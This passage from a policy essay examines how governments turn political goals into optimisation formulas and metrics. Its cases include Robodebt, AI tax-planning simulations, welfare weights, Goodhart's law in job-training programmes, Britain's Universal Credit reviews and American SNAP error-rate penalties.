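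The commission heard from the mothers of young people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its report described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", which the Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes at its opening. The scheme also failed by the measure its planners had chosen, because it saved about 406 million dollars but cost about 971 million to run, suspend and wind up.

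## Writing a policy goal as a formula

The Dutch law behind SyRI required officials to combat fraud, and New Zealand's law required its officials to make welfare more efficient and effective. Neither phrase was exact enough to show that legislators had approved the goal of a particular system. A legislature could fix this by voting on a goal written as a formula that a computer can use directly. Premise 2 would then hold almost automatically, because the statute and the software would contain the same formula.

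Optimisation software compares possible decisions and picks the one with the highest score, so somebody has to write a formula for the score before the software can run. Politicians rarely have to express their goals as a formula, and they sometimes have good reasons not to.

### Agreement without a shared purpose

The economist Diane Coyle argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that many policies have no stated aim because they began as compromises between people who wanted different things. A politician who thinks prison should punish and one who thinks it should reform prisoners can both vote for the same sentencing guidelines. During the pandemic, a government could set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it most wanted to help firms with many employees or firms likely to repay.

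Automating the loans would force that decision. Suppose there is money for one more loan of 100,000 euros, and two firms meet the criteria. One is a restaurant with 12 employees and a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and the other is a design studio with 5 employees and a 95 per cent chance. If the loan saves every job at whichever firm gets it, lending to the restaurant would save seven more jobs, while lending to the studio would return 35,000 euros more on average.

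Coyle mentions giving the two aims equal weight, but jobs and euros have no common unit, so equal weight means nothing until someone puts a price on a job. The restaurant gets the loan if that price is above 5,000 euros, and the studio gets it if the price is lower. An official who took applications in order of arrival would also have picked one of them, but parliament would not have had to agree on a price.

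Britain's pandemic school grades show what can happen when software runs without a stated aim. Teachers predicted their pupils' grades and ranked the pupils, and an algorithm then adjusted the predictions, mostly to match each school's grades from earlier years. Excellent pupils at historically weak schools lost university places. The algorithm did not adjust grades in small classes because there was too little data, which helped expensive private schools. After a few days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' predictions.

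The algorithm had a fairly precise goal, which was to prevent grade inflation school by school, although Coyle presents this as a case of an algorithm without a well-defined goal. The public hadn't heard about the goal, and Coyle says that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if they had.

### The case for saying it openly

That last point belongs to the opposing view, which Coyle also helped to develop. In *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, Coyle and Weller (2020) argue that because users must specify what a machine-learning system optimises, explaining one will also mean revealing political choices that used to stay hidden. They expect that the public may have to debate the weights. LSE EUROPP Blog's *The art of following the science* (2021) argues that politicians who answer to voters should make the choices between values, and that nobody should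 hide those choices in a model's assumptions.

Bail is the strongest example for this side. Coyle cites a model in which algorithmic bail decisions would cut the American prison population by 40 per cent without increasing reoffending. The same algorithm might refuse bail to a larger share of people from minority groups. Some scholars welcome the discovery of this conflict, because a legislature can then add a rule, such as equal bail rates across groups, and may still get better results than judges do. Coyle replies that compromises work "by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions", and that exposing the contradictions won't create trust in courts or police forces that people already distrust.

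She is right about how compromises work, but her argument is much weaker once a government has decided to automate. The loan software will contain a price for a job whether or not parliament debates it. If members leave the price out, a contractor will put one in, probably without thinking of it as a price. The software therefore can't preserve the vagueness that helped members agree, and all that remains open is who knows the number. A parliament that can't agree on a price has a good reason to leave the loan decision to officials, who can at least weigh the two firms in front of them.

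Writing a goal as a formula can also make a conflict look more permanent than it is. Fazelpour's *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) questions reading formal trade-offs in machine learning, such as the one between accuracy and fairness, as direct conflicts between social values. In the invented rent-allowance system, a model that finds more overpayments may also send more needless letters to disabled tenants. The agency could ease that conflict by rewriting a confusing form, but a formula that only ranks households for review doesn't include that option.

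The agency also doesn't always have to fix the weights in advance. Champion's *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* discusses search methods that build the priorities among several goals into the optimisation. The computer could instead list every option that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another, and leave the choice to the minister. The restaurant and the studio would both be on his list. He could choose the restaurant without naming a price, although his choice would imply that a job is worth at least 5,000 euros.

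### Value choices beyond the goal

Even an openly debated goal is only one part of an optimisation. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) find value judgements at every stage of the process, from modelling and measurement to computing and application.

A model consists of an objective, the options the decision-maker may choose from, and constraints that rule out some of those options. The same value can be written as an objective or as a constraint. Laufer and colleagues imagine a city that wants good transport for poor districts without overspending. It can hire private companies that maximise profit and must provide a minimum service to those districts, or it can have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both designs include access and cost, but the first treats access as a constraint. A constraint gives the companies no reason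 to do more than the minimum, so they will tend to stop there.

The cruel cut to the rent allowance was an optimisation of this kind, with the saving as its constraint. Parliament's objective was to affect as few households as possible, and this ruined 5,000 of them. Minimising the largest loss to any household would have led to the 15-euro cut for everyone. Both versions take the money from the rent allowance because nobody put any other budget on the list of options.

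Many real problems are too hard for a computer to solve exactly, so programmers solve a simpler version or accept an answer within a known distance of the best one. This is often sensible, but two plans whose scores differ by 1 per cent may place the burden on entirely different families. In that case, a programmer who accepts the first adequate answer has unintentionally chosen which families bear the burden.

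Officials who apply the result may treat "optimal" as a justification. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be made optimal by narrowing the options and framing the objective to suit it. The government in the example could truthfully call either cut optimal, so tenants would learn nothing from the word unless they also knew the objective and the constraints.

### Means and ends

In *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (European Political Science, 2020), König and Wenzelburger defend a version of the idea that politicians should set goals and software should find the best way to reach them. They argue that politics has no "ground truth", the set of known right answers that a learning system needs to train on, because citizens with legitimate but opposed views disagree about what a good result would be. Optimisation needs a goal to start from, but democratic politics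 is partly a way of working out what the goals should be and changing them when people come to see an issue differently.

They would therefore allow algorithms where the objective is clear and stable and similar decisions recur often enough to learn from. Abortion law fails the first condition. A tax decision in a financial crisis may fail the second, even if everyone wants to protect jobs, because no earlier crisis was quite like it. Scanning reports of side effects from medicines, as the US Food and Drug Administration has done in a pilot, meets both conditions fairly well.

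But choosing the means often involves further choices about goals. König and Wenzelburger concede that after politicians have set an objective, someone must still decide what to optimise and how good a result has to be, and that political actors can exploit this discretion. If a statute says only "support struggling businesses", valuing a job at 5,000 euros looks like a detail of implementation, although it is part of the goal. Their division of labour protects parliament's role only if the statute settles such questions, which brings back the problem of agreeing on a formula.

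### Adding people together

The hardest part of writing any such formula is deciding how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Economists do this with a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes for a whole society by combining the outcomes of its members. A simple one adds up everyone's income. Another multiplies that total by a measure of equality.

Take a society of three people. Under one policy their incomes are 10, 20 and 70, and under another they are 25, 25 and 30. To measure equality, start with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It adds up the gaps between everyone's incomes, counting each pair twice, and divides by 2 × N × total income, where N is the number of people. Under the first policy the gaps are 10, 50 and 60, so the Gini is 240 ÷ 600 = 0.4. Equality is then

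1 − Gini × N/(N − 1),

which equals 1 when everyone has the same income and 0 when one person has all of it.

| | Incomes 10, 20, 70 | Incomes 25, 25, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 80 |
| Gini | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Equality | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Total × equality | 40 | 75 |

The first policy gives the higher total income, but the second gives the higher product. More data about the three people won't settle which measure to use. As the economist Maximilian Kasy argues in an essay on data-based decisions, policymakers can't use data to avoid taking sides in conflicts over who gets what.

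For three people, the product of prosperity and equality simplifies to twice the lowest income plus the middle one, so the highest income has no effect on it. The first policy scores 2 × 10 + 20 = 40 and the second scores 2 × 25 + 25 = 75. If the richest person's income under the first policy rose from 70 to 1,000, the total would rise to 1,030, equality would fall to about 0.04, and the product would still be 40. In larger groups, the weight on each income falls in equal steps from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. A parliament might well vote for the product without realizing this, because it sounds like an even balance between prosperity and equality.

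Some people would defend those weights. But a member who voted for "balance" has not obviously agreed that a gain to the richest person is worth nothing, and wouldn't learn from the bill that the weights treat it that way.

### A simulated tax planner

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used this product as one of the goals for a system that designs income taxes. In their simulation, 4 or 10 software agents gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses for money. The agents differ in skill, so the same house can earn one agent 10 coins and another 30. A simulated government, called the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax year and shares the revenue equally among the agents. By trial and error, each agent learns to end up with more money for less work, and the planner learns to raise the score its designers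 chose.

The researchers compared the planner's taxes with those set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where 100 workers each make one decision, the planner set almost the same taxes as the formula. In the trading world with four agents, the planner's taxes scored 12 per cent higher than the Saez taxes on total income multiplied by equality, and 8 per cent higher on a second goal. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

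Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. But in the simulation, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone when the tax on high incomes rose, so the poorest agents, who sold them, earned less. The planner did better than the alternatives even though the well-off agents learned to bunch their income into particular years to pay less tax.

Whether such a result counts as a success depends on the formula. *The AI Economist* (2020), the paper that introduced the system, reports that its taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered production by 11 per cent compared with no taxes. This is an 11 per cent loss if the goal is total income, but a gain of roughly 31 per cent if the goal is equality multiplied by production (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). The choice of formula also changed the ranking of the taxes the planner was competing against. In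 the 2022 experiments, the Saez taxes always beat a version of the American federal income tax on the second goal, but the federal tax often came out ahead on the product.

The researchers call that second goal "utilitarian", a name that usually suggests counting everyone equally, but they weighted each agent's well-being by the inverse of its income. An agent with 10 coins therefore counted seven times as much as one with 70. They stated this in their methods, but a minister who announced a "utilitarian" tax policy might not disclose how it weighted people.

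The researchers set both objectives without input from voters, which is unobjectionable in a simulation. They write that their results are not ready for real policy, and they warn that someone could use a larger version to increase inequality and deflect responsibility onto the AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on the welfare function and on which behaviours the simulation includes. For example, the agents could shift income between years but couldn't conceal it.

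A parliament that wanted to adopt such a system could vote on the goal, the formula, the tax rates or the planner itself. If it approved only the goal of "equality and productivity", the programmers would choose the formula. A vote for the formula would settle the weights, though members might misunderstand which weights they were choosing. A vote on the seven tax rates would let every citizen work out her own bill, but the researchers admit that they can't give an intuitive explanation of the rates, which were highest on middle incomes and much lower just above and below them. The planner could also change the rates every year, so a parliament that approved the planner itself would be approving taxes that nobody had seen.

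Newer systems replace the simple agents with language models, the software behind chatbots. The LLM Economist, which Seth Karten and colleagues presented in 2025, simulates up to a hundred workers with incomes and backgrounds drawn from American census statistics. Each worker decides how much to work based on a written description of its circumstances. Another language model, the planner, proposes tax rates for the existing federal brackets. The paper reports higher total welfare than under Saez's solution, and a further gain when the simulated workers vote periodically.

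These simulated workers may behave more like people than the house-builders do, but their votes can't authorise a tax. At most, those votes predict how real people would vote, and even real people misjudged what welfare claimants wanted.

### A rule trained on votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to design a rule for sharing money that most players would prefer. They used real people's votes instead of writing down a welfare function. Several of the same researchers describe the experiment in detail in a later review, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025).

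Four players received coins in each round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by a fixed multiple, and a rule then divided it among them. In the unequal version, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received fewer, sometimes only 2. Each participant played under two rules and voted for one of them.

In a hypothetical round, one player starts with 10 coins and the others with 4 each. Together they give 11 coins to the fund, which doubles to 22.

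| Player | Coins given | Equal shares | In proportion to coins given | In proportion to share of own coins given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 5 of 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Poor, gives all | 4 of 4 | 5.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Poor, gives half | 2 of 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Poor, gives nothing | 0 of 4 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Equal shares reward the player who gave nothing, and people soon stop contributing. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contribute keeps contributions up but preserves the rich player's advantage, so the three others tend to dislike it. The system learned a rule close to the one in the last column, with a penalty added for players who gave a small share of what they had. They got very little back, which pushed everyone towards giving at least half. New groups of players preferred this rule to rules designed by the researchers or by human participants who took the planner's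 role.

Training took more votes than people could practically cast, so the researchers recorded human games, built software players that imitated the human players, and trained the system to win the imitators' votes. They then tested it on people. In a later method, they started from a random rule and alternated between collecting human votes and retraining the system. After about seven rounds, the system's rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed.

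Here too, the researchers rather than the players chose the objective, which was to win a majority. They also chose the game and recruited the players. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that majority rule risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views. One of the four players was richer than the other three, so a rule could win every vote while treating her badly. She was protected mostly because the others needed her contributions, whereas the 5,000 households who lost their rent allowance had nothing comparable to withhold.

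Still, these voters knew more than most legislators do, because they had lived under both rules before choosing. One player may have voted for the winning rule because it paid her well, another because she thought it fair, and a third because it punished freeloaders. Coyle describes the same kind of agreement in politics, where people accept a measure for different reasons, and the method works without making them settle their differences. The players also had no chance to persuade one another. Tacchetti and colleagues call such voting a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation and institutions, and they hope that language models may eventually help people reach agreement by talking. They also warn that people who know their votes will train a system may vote strategically.

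### Reading the weights from an existing programme

A government that can't agree on a formula might infer one from its existing policies. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight infer the welfare weights that would justify the choices made in a programme.

Suppose a programme gives two households the same priority, although aid would raise the first household's well-being by 30 points and the second's by 10. If the programme is trying to do as much good as possible, equal priority makes sense only if

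30 × (weight of the first) = 10 × (weight of the second),

so a point for the second household must count three times as much. Someone who looked only at the priorities would have concluded that the programme valued the two equally.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families who sent their children to school and to health checks. They used machine learning to estimate how much each household gained. The programme gave indigenous households higher priority than others, but these households also gained so much more from the aid that their implied weight was lower than that of other households.

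The weights show what the officials who designed the programme would have had to believe if they had known the gains and been trying to maximise welfare. In fact they selected households by poverty and didn't have these estimates of who would gain most, so it doesn't follow that any official thought indigenous families mattered less. The politicians who backed PROGRESA approved help for poor families, and nobody calculated the weights until about 25 years after the programme began.

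The method is therefore more useful for questioning a programme than for setting the goal of its replacement. Legislators can look at the implied weights, ask whether they intended them, and change the priorities if they didn't. A contractor who copied the weights into new software would make a side effect of the old selection rule the official objective.

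## From the goal to the number that measures success

A parliament that votes on an exact formula still needs numbers to put into it. Premise 4 of the minister's argument, that the system's metric measures its objective, is false in the invented rent-allowance system. The minister wanted every household to receive the correct amount, but the managers measured success by the money recovered per review.

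Measurement validity is the degree to which a metric captures what it is supposed to measure. A metric can be precise without being valid, as when someone uses a bathroom scale accurate to the nearest gram to measure height. Money recovered per review is precise to the cent, which may be why nobody at the agency asked what it left out.

### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

A statistical model can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues use "target-construct mismatch" to mean a gap between the target variable and the "construct", which is what the developer cares about. Often nobody can observe the construct. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show only who was arrested, and that depends partly on where the police patrol. The goal may also be too vague to measure, or have more aspects than one variable can capture. Or the developer may want something the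 public doesn't, as when a police force maximises speeding tickets but residents want safer roads.

One of their examples is ImpactPro, a product that helped American health providers choose patients for extra care. The construct was medical need and the target was the cost of treatment. Sick people who struggle to get treatment cost little, so the model scored them as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

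Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this. If a developer reports that a model is 90 per cent accurate, that figure measures how well it predicts costs, and it is not evidence about need until someone has compared need with cost. Social scientists also use stand-ins, but mostly to study groups. In a benefit system, a mismatch between the stand-in and what it represents can determine what happens to a particular person.

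This is one of seven flaws that lead Wang and colleagues to presume predictive optimisation illegitimate until a system's developers justify it. They looked for all seven in eight widely used systems and report at least partial evidence of each flaw in each system. Another flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, tutoring won't keep her. Austria's employment service likewise scored jobseekers by their chances of finding work, rather than by how much help would improve those chances. Models also tend to work poorly on populations that differ from those in their data. Some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so its thresholds lead them to detain too many people.

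One reply to this presumption is that the alternatives are no better. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose study of housing authorities favoured explicit targets, point out that officials who write rules by hand seldom test whether the rules achieve their goals. An income limit is a crude measure of need, and it treats a family one euro above the line the same as a rich one. Wang and colleagues answer that a well-designed formula simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning, and that governments can test their rules, though such tests are slow and expensive.

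Johnson and Zhang are right that mismatch isn't unique to machine learning. But a legislature can defend an income limit as its choice about whom to help, whereas people usually defend a model by saying that it predicts well, and that defence fails if the model predicts the wrong thing.

In another reply, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some decisions need only a prediction. Whether to carry an umbrella depends on the chance of rain, and carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no policy problem that is really like this. Benefit reviews come fairly close, since checking a claim can't alter whether last year's payment was correct. But the comparison fails when a review turns out to be unneeded, because the burden falls on someone who had no choice, whereas an unneeded umbrella is a small nuisance to the person who chose to carry it.

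Narayanan, one of the paper's four authors, has since argued in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that researchers should study the whole bureaucracy around an algorithm rather than the model alone, because the algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. He also thinks that checks for bias have crowded out checks of validity. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether it can identify good workers. One product gave the same performance a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video.

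If the harm comes mostly from the bureaucracy, a presumption against one kind of software looks too narrow, since a hand-coded rule in a careless agency can ruin just as many people. There is still a case for putting the burden of proof on the agency, because it has the case files and can compare the target with the goal, unlike a tenant who has only a letter asking for bank statements.

### When people work to the number

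A valid metric may stop being valid after an agency starts rewarding people for it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more a social indicator matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it and distort whatever it was meant to monitor. These claims are known as Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, and several mechanisms produce the effects they describe.

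Some of the damage needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose the rent-allowance agency has 40 local offices, which recover 200 euros per review on average. Half of the variance between offices comes from how well they work and half from luck, such as one enormous overpayment. The best estimate of an office's real advantage is then

measured advantage × (variance from real differences ÷ total variance).

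An office that recovers 260 euros is 60 above the average, but its real advantage is probably about 60 × 0.5 = 30 euros. A minister who picks the top office and copies its methods has chosen it partly because it had a lucky year. Software that flags the households with the highest scores has a similar problem if the scores contain errors, because it also flags households whose risk it has overestimated.

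People also move their effort to whatever the agency counts. Imagine a caseworker who spends four hours a day on overpayments, recovering 150 euros an hour, and four on underpayments, getting 200 euros an hour to families who were owed it. She corrects 1,400 euros of errors a day. When her managers start counting only money recovered, she spends all eight hours on overpayments. Without any dishonesty on her part, the metric doubles from 600 to 1,200 euros a day, while the total errors she corrects fall from 1,400 to 1,200.

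Finally, people can manipulate the count. If managers add up the debts in March and the tribunal sits in June, an office might record a debt that it expects the tribunal to cancel. The people being scored may have incentives too. Wang and colleagues cite a proposed American score for allocating kidneys, which predicted how long patients would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, so the score would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health. Probably few would have acted on it, but a manager with a bonus at stake would be much more easily tempted to manipulate the count.

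### Job training in the 1980s and 1990s

Economists have studied these effects most closely in the training programmes that the United States ran under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. Congress wanted to raise the employment and earnings of disadvantaged people. Success would be the difference between what a trainee earned and what she would have earned without training, but nobody can observe the second figure for any individual. The government therefore set local agencies standards for results it could observe, such as how many trainees had a job when they left and what those jobs paid, and states gave bonuses to agencies that beat the standards.

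One hypothetical applicant would earn 20,000 dollars next year without training and 20,500 with it. Another would earn 4,000 without training and 8,000 with it. Training the second applicant would raise earnings eight times as much, but training the first would make the agency's figures look better.

Critics expected agencies to take the applicants who were easiest to place, a practice called cream-skimming. The evidence was mixed. James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber studied a training centre in Texas and found that its caseworkers favoured the least employable applicants, against their financial incentive. These caseworkers apparently cared more about helping poor people than about the bonus, so an incentive doesn't by itself determine how people behave.

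Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found clearer evidence of manipulation. An agency's results depended on whether a trainee had a job on the day she formally left the programme, and the agency had some freedom to choose the day. Agencies kept unemployed trainees enrolled after their training ended, in case they found work, and timed the departures to win larger awards. Courty and Marschke also found that this made the training itself less effective.

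The most damaging result for premise 4 came from a randomised experiment. Researchers assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites either to a group that could enter the programme or to one that couldn't, and used the difference in later earnings to measure the programme's effect. Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Smith compared these effects with the short-term measures used to reward agencies. The relationship was weak, and for some measures it was negative. A state that rewarded its best-scoring agencies was therefore not necessarily rewarding the ones that helped people most.

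The Labor Department revised the standards by dropping a measure of cost per placement. It also began checking employment about three months after trainees left, so there was less to gain from choosing when they left. But measuring wages later still doesn't show what a person would have earned without the training.

### A harm left out is a harm set to zero

A metric can also distort decisions by omitting a cost, and for benefit reviews the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. The earlier formula for the review threshold weighed a missed overpayment against a needless review but ignored the agency's own expenses. Now let R be the value of correcting an error, B the harm that a needless review does to a claimant, and c the cost of carrying out any review. If the probability of an error is p, a review brings an expected gain of p × R and an expected harm of (1 − p) × B, and it costs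 c either way. It is worthwhile when

p × R > (1 − p) × B + c.

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (R + B) > B + c, and therefore

p > (B + c) / (R + B).

Suppose that correcting an error is worth 1,000 euros and a review costs 100. If a needless review does the claimant no harm, B is 0 and the agency should review anyone whose probability of an error is above 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 per cent. If the harm is valued at 300 euros, the threshold rises to 400 ÷ 1,300, or about 31 per cent. A household with a 20 per cent chance of an error would be reviewed under the first assumption but not the second.

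Leaving B out makes the software produce the same result as setting B to zero, which is almost certainly the wrong value. This is true even if the official left it out, as she may say, because nobody can put a price on two weeks of worry.

### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed a trial in which machine learning helps choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, its programme for checking existing claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department says staff will always make the decisions. A spokesperson said the reviews had already saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that only 21 per cent of the reviews find a payment error.

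The reviews began in 2022. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the department has so far selected claims mostly by using fairly simple rules to find signs of error, and some at random. An agent gives the claimant two weeks to provide evidence, then interviews her by telephone. If she misses the deadline, the department may suspend her payments. Agents are supposed to correct underpayments as well as overpayments, and they can pause a review if, for example, the claimant is in hospital.

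The programme's main measure of success is the saving in benefit spending. This consists of past overpayments that agents find and an estimate of the future overpayments they prevent. An underpaid claimant adds nothing to it. The 21 per cent figure is a "hit rate", the share of reviewed claims that turn out to be incorrect, and it ignores how large the error was. These metrics can point to different people, as three invented claims show:

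| | Chance of an error | Size of the error | Expected saving | Expected error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 50% | £100 overpaid | £50 | £50 |
| Claim B | 10% | £4,000 overpaid | £400 | £400 |
| Claim C | 30% | £2,000 underpaid | £0 | £600 |

A model trained to raise the hit rate would choose claim A, and one trained to raise savings would choose B. If the goal is to pay people the correct amount, the agent should start with C.

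A hit rate of 21 per cent means that roughly four in five people were reviewed needlessly, but it can be reasonable if the errors are large. The National Audit Office's figures allow a rough test. In 2024–25 the department reviewed 924,000 claims, found 20 per cent of them incorrect and put the savings at 478 million pounds, or about 2,590 pounds for each incorrect claim. Over the three years to March 2025, a review cost about 311 pounds on average. With R at 2,590 pounds and c at 311 pounds, the threshold is 12 per cent if B is zero, so the average review was easily worthwhile. If a needless review harms a claimant by 300 pounds, the threshold rises to 21 per cent, and the average review was not quite worthwhile. The average review breaks even when B is about 260 pounds.

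This calculation is crude. It relies on the department's own estimate of the overpayments it prevented, and it gives no value to correcting an underpayment. It also uses averages, although a new model should be judged by whether the last claim it selects is worth reviewing. But it shows that the programme's merits depend heavily on a number that appears in neither headline figure.

The number is unlikely to be trivial. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. Twenty-two interviews are too few to establish the average harm, but the department could estimate it by surveying a few thousand of the people it has cleared. According to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia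 DWP*, the Administrative Fairness Lab says that claimants often have to find documents that are several years old, and it wants the department to explain why it chose each claimant and to review nobody more than once a year. Either change would reduce B, which would make more reviews worthwhile.

The hit rate raises a different doubt, about whether the targeting works. The department found errors in 20 per cent of targeted reviews, but in 24 per cent of a random sample of claims it tested for its annual statistics. It told the National Audit Office that the two figures aren't comparable, because it counts any error of 10 pence or more in the random sample but looks for large errors in the reviews. That is a fair answer, and the department could check it by separately reporting the savings and hit rate for the claims it chooses at random for review under the programme. The machine-learning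 trial needs the same comparison to show what the model adds.

The Department for Work and Pensions has one established model, which since 2022 has flagged risky requests for advances, early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit. The National Audit Office reports that the model was about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk, but referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that the department had enough data to test. The department told a parliamentary committee that the model had directly saved less than 5 million pounds in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected.

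A minister was asked in parliament how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for protected groups. The minister replied that the department doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives no figures by group but includes a commitment to save 14.6 billion pounds by 2030–31. The reply is consistent with the trial, because the department doesn't class these reviews as fraud investigations. But an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team, so a model could start a process that ends in an investigation without referring the claim directly.

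A savings target also leaves out people who are paid too little. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* puts underpayments caused by official mistakes at 1.2 billion pounds in 2024–25. Claimants missed a further 3.7 billion or so because they hadn't reported a change, such as a worsening disability. Together, these amounts are about half the 9.5 billion the department overpaid. The National Audit Office left underpayments out of its investigation, although it notes that the department must by law pay people in full.

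Overpayments are a real problem, and the department seems to be reducing them. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) reported that the overpayment rate for Universal Credit had fallen to 8.5 per cent, from a peak of 14.7 per cent in 2021–22. This rate is a better measure than savings because it comes from an annual random sample, so an agent can't improve it by recording more debts. The department also uses this sample to estimate underpayments. Britain therefore already has most of what it needs to judge whether people receive the correct amount but, like Australia with Robodebt, it has set its largest target in money saved.

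### The error rate for American food aid

The United States has gone further and written an error rate into law. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, helps people on low incomes buy food. States run it, and the federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of the benefits. Every month, state reviewers re-examine a sample of households that received SNAP, and federal reviewers check some of their work. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, divided by the benefits paid. If a sample of households received 100,000 dollars, of which 7,000 was overpaid, and other households in it were underpaid by 3,000, the rate is 10 per cent. Subtracting underpayments from overpayments would give only 4 per cent, because the two kinds of error would partly cancel out.

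In this respect the metric is more valid than Britain's savings figure, because a state can't improve it by underpaying people. Most of the errors it counts are mistakes by caseworkers or households, though politicians often quote it as a fraud rate. It excludes small errors, and the cut-off for fiscal year 2024 was 56 dollars a month.

The payment error rate leaves out wrongful refusals, because its sample includes only households that received benefits. Suppose a mother is entitled to 340 dollars a month. If a caseworker awards her 400, the 60-dollar mistake counts toward the state's rate. If he wrongly turns her away, she loses all 340 dollars and the rate doesn't change. The federal government also checks a sample of refusals and terminations, but it reports the results as a separate rate. A state worried only about its payment error rate is therefore safest refusing an applicant with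 complicated earnings.

States have manipulated the rate before. They could once earn bonuses for low error rates and owe penalties for high ones, and several hired a consultant. The Justice Department alleged that, on the consultant's advice, reviewers gave cases with errors extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning the error, looked for reasons to drop those cases from the sample, and asked recipients leading questions. Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about 7 million dollars in 2017 to settle these claims, and Texas and Florida later paid more. The federal government found the data so unreliable that it published no national rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66 per cent in 2014 and 6.30 per cent in 2017, when publication resumed under tighter controls. Some of that increase may have been real, but nobody can say how much, because the earlier figure was unreliable. Congress abolished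 the bonuses in 2018.

Then in July 2025 it raised the stakes enormously. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, as passed, states start paying part of the cost of benefits in fiscal year 2028, and the share depends on the payment error rate. For a state whose residents receive 1 billion dollars a year in SNAP, the bill would be:

| Payment error rate | State's share | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
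| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

The national rate for fiscal year 2024 was 10.93 per cent, made up of 9.26 per cent in overpayments and 1.67 per cent in underpayments. Only eight states were below 6 per cent.

The law is sensible in one respect, because a state that decides who gets federal money, and pays nothing when it gets the amount wrong, has too little reason to train its staff or replace an old computer system. But under the steps in the table, a state at 10.1 per cent can save 50 million dollars a year by lowering its rate by a fraction of a point. Demanding more paperwork may be an easier way to do that than calculating benefits more accurately, and the rate doesn't count eligible people who give up on the paperwork.

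Chance also affects a state's measured error rate, because the rate is estimated from a sample. Under the older penalty system, the government had to be 95 per cent confident that a state's rate was too high before penalizing it. The new cost shares make no allowance for sampling error, so two states with the same true error rate can fall on different sides of a threshold and owe amounts that differ by tens of millions of dollars.

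The legislature chose the metric and set the thresholds in an open vote, which is more than the Dutch or New Zealand parliaments did. That makes it easier to hold members responsible for these choices, but the metric still doesn't measure whether hungry people get the food aid they are due. The Act even rewards some failure by giving a state an extra year or two before it has to pay if its error rate for 2025 or 2026 is above roughly 13.3 per cent. A state that cuts its rate from 14 to 13 per cent could therefore have to start paying sooner.

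## Who chooses the metrics

American legislators wrote the SNAP error rate and its thresholds into law, which is unusual. More often they vote for a goal and leave an agency to turn it into a plan. The agency hires a contractor to build the software, and a programmer picks any numbers the contract left open. By then, nobody may remember that anyone made a choice or who was entitled to make it.

### How the choice travels down

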